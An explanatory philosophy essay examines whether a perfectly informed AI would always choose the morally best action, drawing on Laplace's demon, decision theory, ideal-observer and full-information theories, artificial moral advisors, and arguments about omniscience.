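# Would a perfectly informed AI always choose the morally best action?

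## The question and the steps from knowing to acting rightly

Moral philosophers have long asked whether people do wrong only because they do not know enough. The question has practical importance for AI because an AI system could come to know far more than the people who rely on it. One answer is that an agent with all the information would always do what is morally best. An agent here is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a committee or a machine. Michele Campolo made a version of this claim, limited to conscious agents, in the title of an August 2025 essay, *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*.

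Several steps lie between having information and acting rightly, including forecasting, choosing and being moved to act. Perfect information guarantees right action only if none of these steps can fail.

### Wrong acts that come from ignorance

The inference attracts people because a great deal of harm does come from ignorance. Between 1943 and 1988, childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The systematic review *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) pooled the studies available by 1970 and found that the odds of sudden infant death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (odds ratio 2.93, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). The reviewers estimated that properly reviewing the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK and at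 least 50,000 across Europe, the USA and Australasia.

Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies' sleeping position*, part of a guide to medical evidence, reports that millions of parents dutifully followed harmful advice about how to lay their babies down to sleep, and that deaths fell dramatically once the advice changed. The parents wanted to protect their children but lacked one fact about how to do it. If all wrongdoing were like this, enough information would end it.

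People can have the facts without working out what follows from them. In this case, the studies existed by 1970, but nobody had put them together, so the missing knowledge was partly a conclusion that people could have drawn from facts already recorded.

Other wrong acts have other sources. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine on the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguishes them using cases about a baby and some candy. A kind adult lets the baby enjoy its candy, unaware that the candy contains a deadly poison. A second adult sees a label that reads "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" but fails to draw the obvious conclusion. A third sincerely believes that one should never be kind to anybody under the age of eleven. The first adult lacks a fact, the second reasons badly, and the third holds a false moral belief. It is not obvious that any number of ordinary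 facts would correct that belief. A fourth person throws harmless candy into the dirt for fun, knowing what he is doing. Anyone who thinks that information is enough for acting rightly has to say that he too lacks some knowledge, perhaps of what the loss is like for the child.

### A dam above two valleys

A hypothetical case helps separate the parts of the inference. A dam stands above two inhabited valleys, one to the east and one to the west. The reservoir is nearly full and a storm is approaching. The dam's controller, who may be a person or an AI, can release water east, release it west, or hold it.

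Saying that this controller has all the information can mean at least four things, each more generous than the one before.

"Perfectly informed" could mean knowing all the present non-moral facts, which are those a person can state without calling anything good, bad, right or wrong. The controller would know the water level, every crack in the concrete, and the location of every droplet in the clouds and every person in the valleys. It would not know from these facts alone where the rain will fall.

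A more generous reading adds the laws of nature and unlimited computation. The controller could then try to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's. Unlimited computation also brings what logicians call logical omniscience, which is knowing everything that follows from what one knows. A logically omniscient doctor who had the sleep studies in 1970 would have seen at once what followed from them together.

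An even more generous assumption is that the controller knows all truths about the future, including what each option would lead to. To compare its options, it needs counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had something else been done. A correct forecast need not include these. If the controller is in fact going to release water east, the forecast describes the water going east, but it need not say what would have happened if the controller had held the water. The controller would also know the outcomes of any events that the laws of nature leave to chance, which no calculation could supply.

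The highest level includes all of these and the moral truths, if there are any. A controller at this level would know how many houses each release would flood and whether it is morally permitted to flood one house to save ten. Some philosophers think adding the moral truths is unnecessary, because they define the right act by the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial.

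"Full information" is the standard shorthand for knowledge of every non-moral fact that bears on a choice. Anyone who relies on the term in an argument has to specify whether those facts include the future and the agent's own acts. A perfectly informed agent is one that has full information, however powerful it is and whatever it wants.

### Laplace's demon

The best-known perfectly informed being comes from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902) by the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything that exists, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. Nothing would be uncertain for it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers named this being Laplace's demon.

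The demon needs the data, the laws and the power to calculate. Laplace thinks these are enough because he holds that nothing occurs without a cause. He argues that the present state of the universe is therefore the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. He includes human choices, because he thinks even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. At the dam, the demon would therefore foresee both the storm and which villagers will ignore the siren.

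Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as the same one that appeared in 1531 and 1607, and Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would change the date of its return. Laplace took the comet's reappearance as a success for this method and saw no reason to limit it to comets. He wrote that a molecule of air or vapour follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. A storm is a very large number of such molecules. But he did not expect anyone to manage the calculation, because he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

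On this view, probability measures ignorance. Laplace gives an example with three urns, A, B and C, one of which holds only black balls while the other two hold only white ones. Someone who knows only this should give a probability of 1/3 that a ball drawn from C will be black. Someone who also knows that A holds white balls should give 1/2, and someone who knows that both A and B hold white balls can be certain the ball will be black. The contents of C are the same in all three cases. For the demon, every probability is 0 or 1. A forecast of "50% chance of rain in the east" reflects the forecaster's incomplete knowledge.

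Van Strien argues in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) that Laplace based his determinism on general philosophical principles, chiefly the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. He had not proved it from physics. Van Strien points out that a proof from mechanics would have needed a theorem about unique solutions to differential equations, which mathematicians developed only later.

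The passage also combines two ideas that philosophers now separate. Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes what happens afterward. Predictability concerns what a particular being could work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats the two as logically independent for finite predictors: a world could follow strict laws that nobody inside it could use to forecast it, and parts of a lawless world might still be easy to predict. The entry also indicates how much data the demon needs. If nothing travels faster than light, what happens at one spot a month from now can depend on anything within a light-month of it, a distance that extends far outside the solar system. Even for one dam, the demon would therefore need more than a survey of the local clouds.

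Physicists have since found further difficulties. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* includes quantum mechanics, chaos, and undecidability (the existence of questions that no general procedure can answer) among them.

### Information is not power

A controller that foresees the storm perfectly still cannot stop the rain. If some homes will flood whatever it does, that flooding is not a moral failure. "Morally best" therefore has to mean best among the options open to the agent.

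People who think about very capable agents usually distinguish knowledge from power. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks programmers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew all facts and, separately, that it could bring about any outcome it chose. He then asks whether the code would lead to something bad, a question that would be pointless if knowing everything guaranteed good conduct. Philosophers of religion make a similar distinction. Nagasawa (2017), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in its discussion of omniscience, proposed that a perfect being might have the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence. Such a being could know less than everything if knowing more would reduce its power or benevolence. The proposal treats benevolence as a third attribute that does not automatically follow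 from the other two.

### The good, the right and two kinds of "ought"

"Morally best" is also ambiguous because philosophers distinguish the good from the right. Outcomes can be ranked by how good they are. For example, a flood that kills nobody is better than one that kills ten people. Questions about the right are about whether morality requires, permits or forbids an act.

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has better consequences. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held a version of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, the right act is the one with the largest balance of total good over total bad for everybody. Many other moral theories include constraints, which are moral rules against an act that hold even when breaking them would bring a better outcome. If there is a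 constraint against drowning one person to save several, it may forbid the controller to release water west, even though fewer people would die.

"Ought" needs a similar distinction. The objective ought is what an agent should do given all the facts, whether or not it knows them. The evidence-relative ought is what it should do given its evidence. The two can differ widely, as in a version of the dam case with invented numbers. Suppose the storm will break over one valley and swell its river. Releasing any water there would cause a deadly flood, while holding the water would cause a smaller overflow wherever the storm breaks.

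| | Storm breaks in the east | Storm breaks in the west |
|---|---|---|
| Release east | 100 deaths | 0 deaths |
| Release west | 0 deaths | 100 deaths |
| Hold | 10 deaths | 10 deaths |

If the controller's forecast gives even odds of the storm breaking in the east or the west, the expected number of deaths is 50 for either release and 10 for holding. A controller that aims to minimize expected deaths ought to hold. Yet it can be certain that holding is not what it objectively ought to do, since one of the releases would kill nobody. If *p* is the probability that the storm breaks in the east, releasing west causes 100 × (1 − *p*) expected deaths, so better evidence would favor releasing west over holding only if it raised *p* above 0.9.

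For a perfectly informed controller that can foresee the storm, *p* is 0 or 1 and the conflict disappears. Parfit's account explains why this holds generally. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, he distinguishes what is wrong relative to the facts, to the available evidence and to the agent's beliefs. When the evidence and the beliefs include all the facts, these three judgments must agree. This is the soundest part of the inference, because a perfectly informed agent can't plead ignorance and doesn't need to hedge. But Parfit has a fourth category, acts that the agent believes to be wrong, and knowing every non-moral fact doesn't ensure that those beliefs are correct. Only an agent that also knows the moral truths can be sure that its beliefs about what is wrong agree with the other three judgments.

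### The steps the inference needs

The inference is about what the AI would always do, so a single possible failure refutes it. In the dam case, the inference requires all of the following.

1. The controller can have all the facts that bear on its choice.
2. It can work out from those facts where the rain will fall and how the dam will bear the load.
3. It can do this for a world that contains the controller, in which villagers act on its warnings and its own calculations are among the events to forecast.
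4. It can still deliberate about what to do when its forecast already includes what it is going to do.
5. It can know what each option would lead to, including the two options that it will not take, and including effects long after the storm, such as who moves away and which children come to exist as a result.
6. At least one option is such that no other is better.
7. The option with the best outcome is also the right act, and no constraint forbids it.
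8. The controller recognises the right act, and this recognition moves it to act. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, bears on this step.
9. The controller is able to do the right act, even if the laws of nature and the distant past have already settled which lever it will pull.

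## Why full information might be enough

Two arguments support the view that a perfectly informed agent would do what is morally best. The first, from decision theory (the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain), is that free information does not make choices worse on average, and an agent with all the facts can pick the option that is actually best. The second defines the right act as the one a fully informed agent would approve of or choose.

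### Three drugs

The standard example of what information is worth is a medical case. A doctor has three drugs for a patient. Drug A is sure to relieve the illness but will not cure it completely. One of B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* traces the case to Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) and to Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). The values in the table are illustrative.

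| | B is the cure | C is the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Give A | 80 | 80 |
| Give B | 100 | −1000 |
| Give C | −1000 | 100 |

If the two possibilities are equally likely, giving B has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−1000) = −450, and so does giving C. The doctor should give A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better. If she learned which drug was the cure, she would give it and the outcome would be worth 100 instead of 80, so the information is worth 20. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman 2006) retells the case with values of 75 for the safe drug, 100 for the cure and −100 for death, which makes the same information worth 25.

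Partial information helps less. Suppose a test points to one of B and C as the cure, and is right with probability *q*. Following the test has an expected value of 100*q* − 1000(1 − *q*), which is higher than 80 only if *q* is above about 0.982. A test that is right 98% of the time therefore doesn't help this doctor, because she should give A whatever the result. With a 99% test she should follow the result, because the expected value rises to 89. But about one patient in a hundred will then die, while giving everybody A would have killed nobody. So even when incomplete evidence improves the average result, a doctor who uses it correctly can still kill someone.

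A fully informed doctor has no such problem. Full information here must include what each drug would do to this patient, even the drugs she does not give, but it need not include moral truths. Like the dam's controller who foresees the storm, she gives every possibility a probability of 0 or 1. An act's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Since every outcome but one has a probability of 0, each act's expected value equals its actual value. For a consequentialist, the objective ought and the evidence-relative ought therefore coincide.

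Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, so with different doses and combinations a real doctor has millions of options. Each option has thousands of possible outcomes, meaning complete ways the world might go, and the doctor would have to assign every outcome a value and a probability. A perfectly informed doctor would know the one outcome each option leads to, so she could ignore the probabilities. She would still have to put a value on each outcome, and Feldman points out that philosophers disagree about how to do that.

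### Good's theorem

The drug case is an instance of a general result. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to those based on less. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good answered with a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Schwarz sets out the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. An agent can choose an act *a* now, or after learning the answer *e* to some question. EU(*a*) is the act's expected value now, EU(*a* | *e*) is its expected value after the agent learns *e*, and P(*e*) is the probability that *e* is the answer. Each sum (Σ) runs over all possible answers.

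1. By the rules of probability, an act's expected value now is the weighted average of its expected values after each possible answer: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).
2. Let *a\** be the act that looks best now. Choosing now is worth Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a\** | *e*).
3. An agent that learns first can choose a different act after each answer. Learning first is worth Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*), where "max" selects the act that is best given that answer.
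4. Whatever the answer turns out to be, the best act given that answer is at least as good as *a\**, because *a\** is still available. Learning first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth more if some possible answer would make another act better than *a\**.

For the doctor, choosing now is worth 80 and learning first is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100.

The proof requires that gathering the evidence uses up nothing the agent values, that learning it does not change what any act would achieve, and that the decision to look does not affect the facts in question. After learning *e*, the agent must update by conditionalization, which means replacing its old probabilities with its probabilities given *e*. It must then choose the act with the highest expected value, and its values must stay the same throughout. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*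 (published online in 2022), Paul Graves extended the result to evidence that the agent is not certain of.

The proof works for any set of values, including bad ones. Suppose the doctor wants the patient dead and reverses the sign of every number in the table, so that death is worth 1000 to her, a cure −100 and relief −80. Without information she would give B or C, for an expected value of ½ × 1000 + ½ × (−100) = 450. With information she would be sure of 1000. The information is therefore worth 550 to her, compared with 20 to the doctor who wants to heal the patient. Good's theorem supports the claim that better-informed agents get more of what they value, but showing that they value the right things requires a separate argument.

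### When knowing more makes an agent worse off

Schwarz argues that the proof relies on assumptions its usual presentation leaves unstated, and he gives cases in which they fail. In one, which he adapts from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. Learning who the villain is would spoil the novel, and she would then rather read the biography, so she has good reason not to want the information, even for free.

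In another case, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever of two boxes she expects a player to choose and left the other empty. The player trusts her prediction, so he expects to win $1. Somebody then offers him a note that says which box has the money, and he is 90% confident that the note is true. If he reads it, he will take the box it names and expect to win only $0.90, so he would do better not to read it.

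Schwarz also uses Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected him to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Suppose the player may look inside the closed box before choosing. Once he has looked, he will take both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is there whatever he sees. A predictor who foresees this will leave the closed box empty. According to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that it was done, the player should refuse to look.

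These cases weaken Good's theorem more than they weaken the inference about perfectly informed agents. The reader who knows the ending still chooses the better of the two books she now has, and the player who has looked into the closed box takes all the money available. Each has lost something that only a less informed person could have had. The note causes a loss because it is unreliable, and a note that was certain to be true would cause no loss. So a perfectly informed agent may still choose the best of its options, although its knowledge can leave it with worse options.

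### Ideal observers

Decision theory leaves open which values an agent should have. The definitional argument tries to derive the moral standard from information itself, by identifying what is right with the reactions of a suitably informed judge. Jason Kawall notes that philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding views of this kind, and that a similar being appears in R. M. Hare's work as the "archangel". The best-known version is Roderick Firth's 1952 article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the six features that Firth gave his observer:

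1. It is omniscient about non-moral facts.
2. It is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine and use all those facts at the same time.
3. It is disinterested: it does not favor any person or thing merely for being that particular one.
4. It is dispassionate, so emotions such as love do not affect it.
5. It is consistent in its judgments.
6. In all other respects it is normal, like an average human being.

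On this theory, an act is right if and only if such an observer would approve of it. At the dam, the observer would picture every household in both valleys at once and would have no family in either. Its approval would make releasing the water east the right act. Firth limited its omniscience to non-moral facts because it would be circular to define rightness by the approval of a judge who already knew what was right. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that he did not limit it to the morally relevant facts because he would have needed a standard of moral relevance, which would have assumed part of what he was trying to define.

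Only two of the six features, omniscience and omnipercipience, concern information. Disinterest is a separate requirement, which a perfectly informed controller would fail if it cared only about its employer's property. An AI might also fail to be normal in Firth's sense. So even on Firth's theory, full information is enough only for an agent that already has the other features. The theory also concerns what the observer approves of, so it leaves open what an agent that knew this would do.

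### Full-information theories

Related theories define what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew enough. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of why this is attractive. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. The later desires seem better than the earlier ones, and the information seems to have improved them.

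*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes how philosophers developed the idea. In the simplest theory, something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This fails because I might want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. In the next version, something is good for me if and only if I would desire it with full information about it and its consequences. But I might have the information and fail to understand it, or I might not know what a way of life would be like for me without having experienced it. I might also be bad at choosing means to my ends. In later versions, philosophers therefore imagine a self who understands the information, has experienced every life open to me and reasons well about means and ends.

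Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly goes over the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), defined a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. In Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which includes having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones.

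Smith's theory comes closest to supporting the idea that full information is enough, because it includes moral reasons. A theory of what is good for one person needs a further step, since a moral agent has to consider what is good for everyone. These philosophers also assume that a fully informed being could still deliberate and form preferences, which Derek Baker has denied.

### Whether ideal observers would agree

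Brandt objected to Firth that two observers might have all six features and still react differently to the same act. Two observers who know how many people each release of water would kill might still disagree about flooding a single farmhouse to save a village, perhaps because "normal" human beings vary in how strongly they react to killing. Shemmer gives an example with only one person, a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. If information leaves both belief and unbelief open, knowing everything does not determine what a person will want.

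One reply is to accept that observers may disagree and make the theory relativist, so that an act is right relative to a certain kind of observer. Brandt thought this would keep most of what was attractive in Firth's analysis. Smith instead holds that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, and that if they would not, there are no moral reasons. This keeps morality the same for everyone but makes its existence depend on a convergence that nobody has observed.

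If the relativist reply is correct, a perfectly informed AI might do what is right by one observer's standard and wrong by another's. Two such AIs could agree on every non-moral fact about the dam and still try to pull different levers.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Another objection is that the informed judge these theories describe could not exist. Fully knowing what a life is like seems to require living it, so the judge would need to live every possible life. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. He considers a judge that lives the lives one after another. If it remembers them all, its memories will change what the later lives are like. For example, a villager's contentment may depend on never having known a city, and a judge that remembers ten city lives cannot share it. If the judge forgets each life before starting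 the next, it can experience each one properly, but its verdicts may change from one life to the next, and the theory then needs a way to decide which verdict counts.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different paths, such as a religious or a secular life. Each would turn the chooser into a different person with different values. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't change the chooser's tastes. His example is a choice between a life spent noticing and caring about how other people feel and a life of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate both lives fully, a judge would have to change its character so completely that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Loeb adds practical difficulties, such as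 the lifetimes it would take to learn enough.

Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such a judge to be impossible, only hard to imagine. He also suggests a weaker theory, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. This avoids Rosati's objection, but it also gives up full information. Another reply is that a judge can compare lives accurately enough without reliving them, much as people rank flavors of ice cream without perfect precision. Some pairs of lives might have no correct ranking, and a judge who didn't rank them would not be mistaken.

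A machine might not share the limits of human memory and imagination. But Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits full-information theorists remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If Sobel is right, a judge without those limits might value things so differently that its preferences would be weak evidence of what is good for a human.

### The alien adviser

Rosati argues that even if such a judge could exist, a person might have no reason to care what it wants. She calls the judge an Ideal Advisor. To understand all of a person's options, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel their discomfort to understand it, but if she has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order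 a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate wants one. Shemmer describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the laborer.

Railton's definition is meant to avoid this difficulty by appealing to what the informed self would want the actual self to want, an approach philosophers call the advice model. The informed laborer can love theorems and still see that they would bore his uninformed self. An informed self who has developed a taste for fine wine can advise an actual self who lacks it to save the money.

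Shemmer replies that an adviser needs some standard for turning its own desires into good advice, and Railton does not supply one. If my informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for me, we should conclude that he perversely wants me to suffer, not that hard work is good for me. Full information and skill at achieving one's goals do not rule out such a wish. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would, but benevolence means aiming at a person's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the advice model to show that a perfectly informed agent would act well, because the model only works if the agent already has goodwill.

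Shemmer tries to do without benevolence by requiring that the advice be reasonable and that the adviser could in principle justify it to someone the person has good reason to trust. Rosati herself allows that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to seek better information. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu counts a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of her motivation. Her informed self would then take those ideals into account, even the ones that conflict with her present desires.

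### Whether approval makes an act right

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, an ideal observer might approve of an act because it is right, or the observer's approval might make it right. The link between information and rightness is true by definition only in the second case.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch used this question to challenge the whole family of theories. Sobel summarizes Enoch's analogy with a watch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time is independent of what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to be correct. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to fix it. Likewise, Enoch argues, the natural reason to give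 an observer more information is that it helps the observer detect something independent. Philosophers who think desires create value seem to have no such reason to prefer informed desires to uninformed ones.

Sobel replies with another analogy. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best might make sure that she is equally hungry when she tries each flavor and has no taste of toothpaste in her mouth. They do this so that her preferences respond to what each flavor is really like, and they don't need to assume that one flavor is the correct answer. Information can play the same role in larger choices by giving a person an accurate idea of her options. Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary concept of value.

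Sobel gives a good reason to prefer informed desires about matters of taste, and his defense focuses on well-being. It is harder to believe that drowning a family would become right if enough information led some observer to want it. If the observer instead detects rightness that already exists, someone has to show that non-moral facts and impartiality are enough to detect it. The observer may also need moral information, which Firth deliberately left out.

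### The artificial moral advisor

In 2017, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed building software like Firth's observer. They argue that people fall short of their own moral standards because they lack the time to gather the facts, let biases distort their judgments, and may fail to act even on good judgments because of weak will or low blood sugar. An "artificial moral advisor" would help with the facts and the judgments. Someone who cares about the environment could ask it which bin to put a cup in, and it would look up what the cup is made of and where the waste goes. It could also question people about their values, estimate the expected results of their options and rank the options by how well they fit those values.

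Like Firth's ideal observer, the advisor is dispassionate and consistent. It uses only the non-moral facts that are relevant to the user's values, rather than collecting all of them. It is disinterested unless the user tells it to favor someone. It is not like a normal human being, although Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the person and the software together would be. The largest change from Firth is that the advice depends on the user's principles. A user who cares about animal suffering and one who cares only about price might get different advice about the same restaurants, and both answers would be correct in the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

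This is obviously dangerous, because the advisor would serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore add moral filters, chosen with the help of a group of moral experts. The software might, for example, refuse to give advice about killing or stealing. They accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. With such a filter, the advisor might have nothing to tell the controller of the dam, since every option could kill someone. The designers also set the basic moral limits themselves, which shows that they do not expect information to make the advisor moral. Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism and describe the relativist advisor as a practical first step. When its advice conflicts with the user's intuitions, they hope the user will reconsider both the intuitions and the principles behind the advice.

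Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, use the ideal observer differently, as a model for AI that predicts what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their test case is the allocation of donated kidneys, where a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. may have a few minutes to choose a patient. They use surveys and experiments to find out which features of patients people consider morally relevant. Machine learning then helps to predict the judgments people would make without errors such as confusion or bias. Their version of the theory concerns when we are justified in believing that an act is wrong, so they do not have to claim that the observer's disapproval makes it wrong. The drawback is that the predictions are only as good as the human values they start from.

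Some critics dispute that anyone could write down the right principles for a machine to apply. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that people do not all agree about morality, that moral principles conflict and that few if any hold without exception. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, warn that people who rely on a machine's moral advice may lose the skill of judging for themselves. They argue that an advisor improves people's motivation by inspiring them rather than telling them what to do.

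Language models have changed the debate because many people now ask general-purpose chatbots for moral advice. Lang observes that the advice of commercial language models typically results from massive amounts of training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot's advice may therefore reflect values its user never chose, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would work from values the user had stated. How much this matters depends partly on how readily people follow the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) state their answer in their paper's title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

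## Whether any agent can know everything

Decision theorists and ideal-observer theorists describe what a fully informed agent would choose, so they need such an agent to be at least possible. The objections so far concerned only what the agent would have to experience. Three others, from set theory, the philosophy of self-knowledge and relativity, concern whether it could know all the plain facts.

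### More truths than any set can hold

In the 1980s the American philosopher Patrick Grim argued that nobody could know all truths, because there can be no set of all truths. He relied on the German mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members, even when the set is infinite. A set is a collection of things, and a subset is any selection from it, including none or all of them. A set with three members has eight subsets, and a finite set with *n* members has 2ⁿ.

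To see why, suppose we match each member of a set with one of its subsets. The members that do not belong to their matched subsets form a subset, D. If some member were matched with D, that member would belong to D exactly when it did not, which is a contradiction. So no member is matched with D, and every matching leaves out at least one subset.

*Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) contains the letters in which Plantinga and Grim debated Grim's six-step argument.

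1. Suppose there is a set T that contains all truths.
2. Take one truth, such as "the reservoir is nearly full". For every subset of T, either this truth belongs to the subset or it does not, and whichever is the case is itself a truth.
3. Different subsets yield different truths, so there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
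5. There are therefore more truths than T contains, which contradicts the first step. No set contains all truths.
6. Whatever an omniscient being knew would form a set of all truths, so there can be no omniscient being.

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, accepted that there is probably no set of all truths but denied that this makes it impossible to know every truth. Someone can say that every proposition is either true or not true without first gathering the propositions into a set. In the same way, a being could know every true proposition and believe no false one, even though no set contains everything it knows.

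Grim answered that logicians explain the word "every" using a set of things it ranges over, so Plantinga could not simply do without sets. He also rebuilt the argument using properties. We can start with any property that supposedly belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and call the truths that have it "listed". However we match each listed truth with a property, none will be matched with the property of being a listed truth that lacks its matched property, for the same reason that D had no partner. So there are more properties than listed truths. But for each property there is a different truth, such as the truth that it is a property, so some truths are missing from the list.

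Plantinga denied that this further property exists. If each property is matched with itself, the further property is that of not applying to itself, and it applies to itself exactly when it does not. He admitted that it seems there should be such a property, but he was more certain that every proposition is either true or not true. Grim replied that even if the description does not pick out a property, it still states a condition, and there is a separate truth for every condition, so the argument can be repeated using conditions. He added that mathematicians who rejected constructions of this kind would lose some of their central results.

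Plantinga also argued that Grim's position undermines itself. The claim that no proposition is about all propositions is itself about all propositions. Any argument for it would need at least one premise about all propositions, so if the argument were sound, that premise would not exist. Grim praised this reply and stopped asserting a general conclusion. Instead, whenever somebody proposed a particular being as omniscient, he would show that it had missed a truth. Plantinga thought the premises for each particular case would have the same defect, and the exchange ended without agreement.

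Philosophers are still divided. Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's refutation decisive. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that truths are not separate items that can be sorted and counted, so the lack of a set of them does not rule out omniscience. Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, argue that Grim's reasoning also raises problems for alternatives to the classical doctrine that God knows all truths, but they do not judge whether he is right about the doctrine itself.

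If Grim is right, there is always some truth missing from what an agent knows. The agent could learn that truth, but another would then be missing. His argument does not identify any truth that an agent could never learn.

### Two gods who do not know which is which

An agent could know every true proposition about its world and still be ignorant of something. The philosopher David Lewis argued for this in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) with a story about two gods. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The gods know exactly which possible world they live in, so they know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which of the two he is.

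If one of the gods found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every proposition. Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in correctly ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, rather than in knowing a proposition. He calls this knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

The missing knowledge matters when an agent has to act. Suppose identical controllers run two dams, A and B. The gate at A must open and the gate at B must stay shut, and a mistake at either dam would kill 100 people in the valley below it. Each controller knows this, along with every other fact that one can state without "I", "here" or "now". But neither knows which dam it runs, and each gives the two dams a probability of ½. Whether a controller opens its gate or keeps it shut, the expected number of deaths in its valley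 is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. Learning "I am at dam A" would let the controller reduce this to 0, though it would add nothing to the controller's description of the world.

A controller in this position could even know that the controller at A will open its gate without knowing that it will itself open a gate. Similarly, the gods know that one of them throws manna, but neither knows whether he is the one.

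Ordinary agents get out of this predicament by perceiving things. Lewis takes an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens wanders through the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he can't learn from either book that he is the man in the biography or where he is standing. He can, however, see what is around him. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world has that view, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is.

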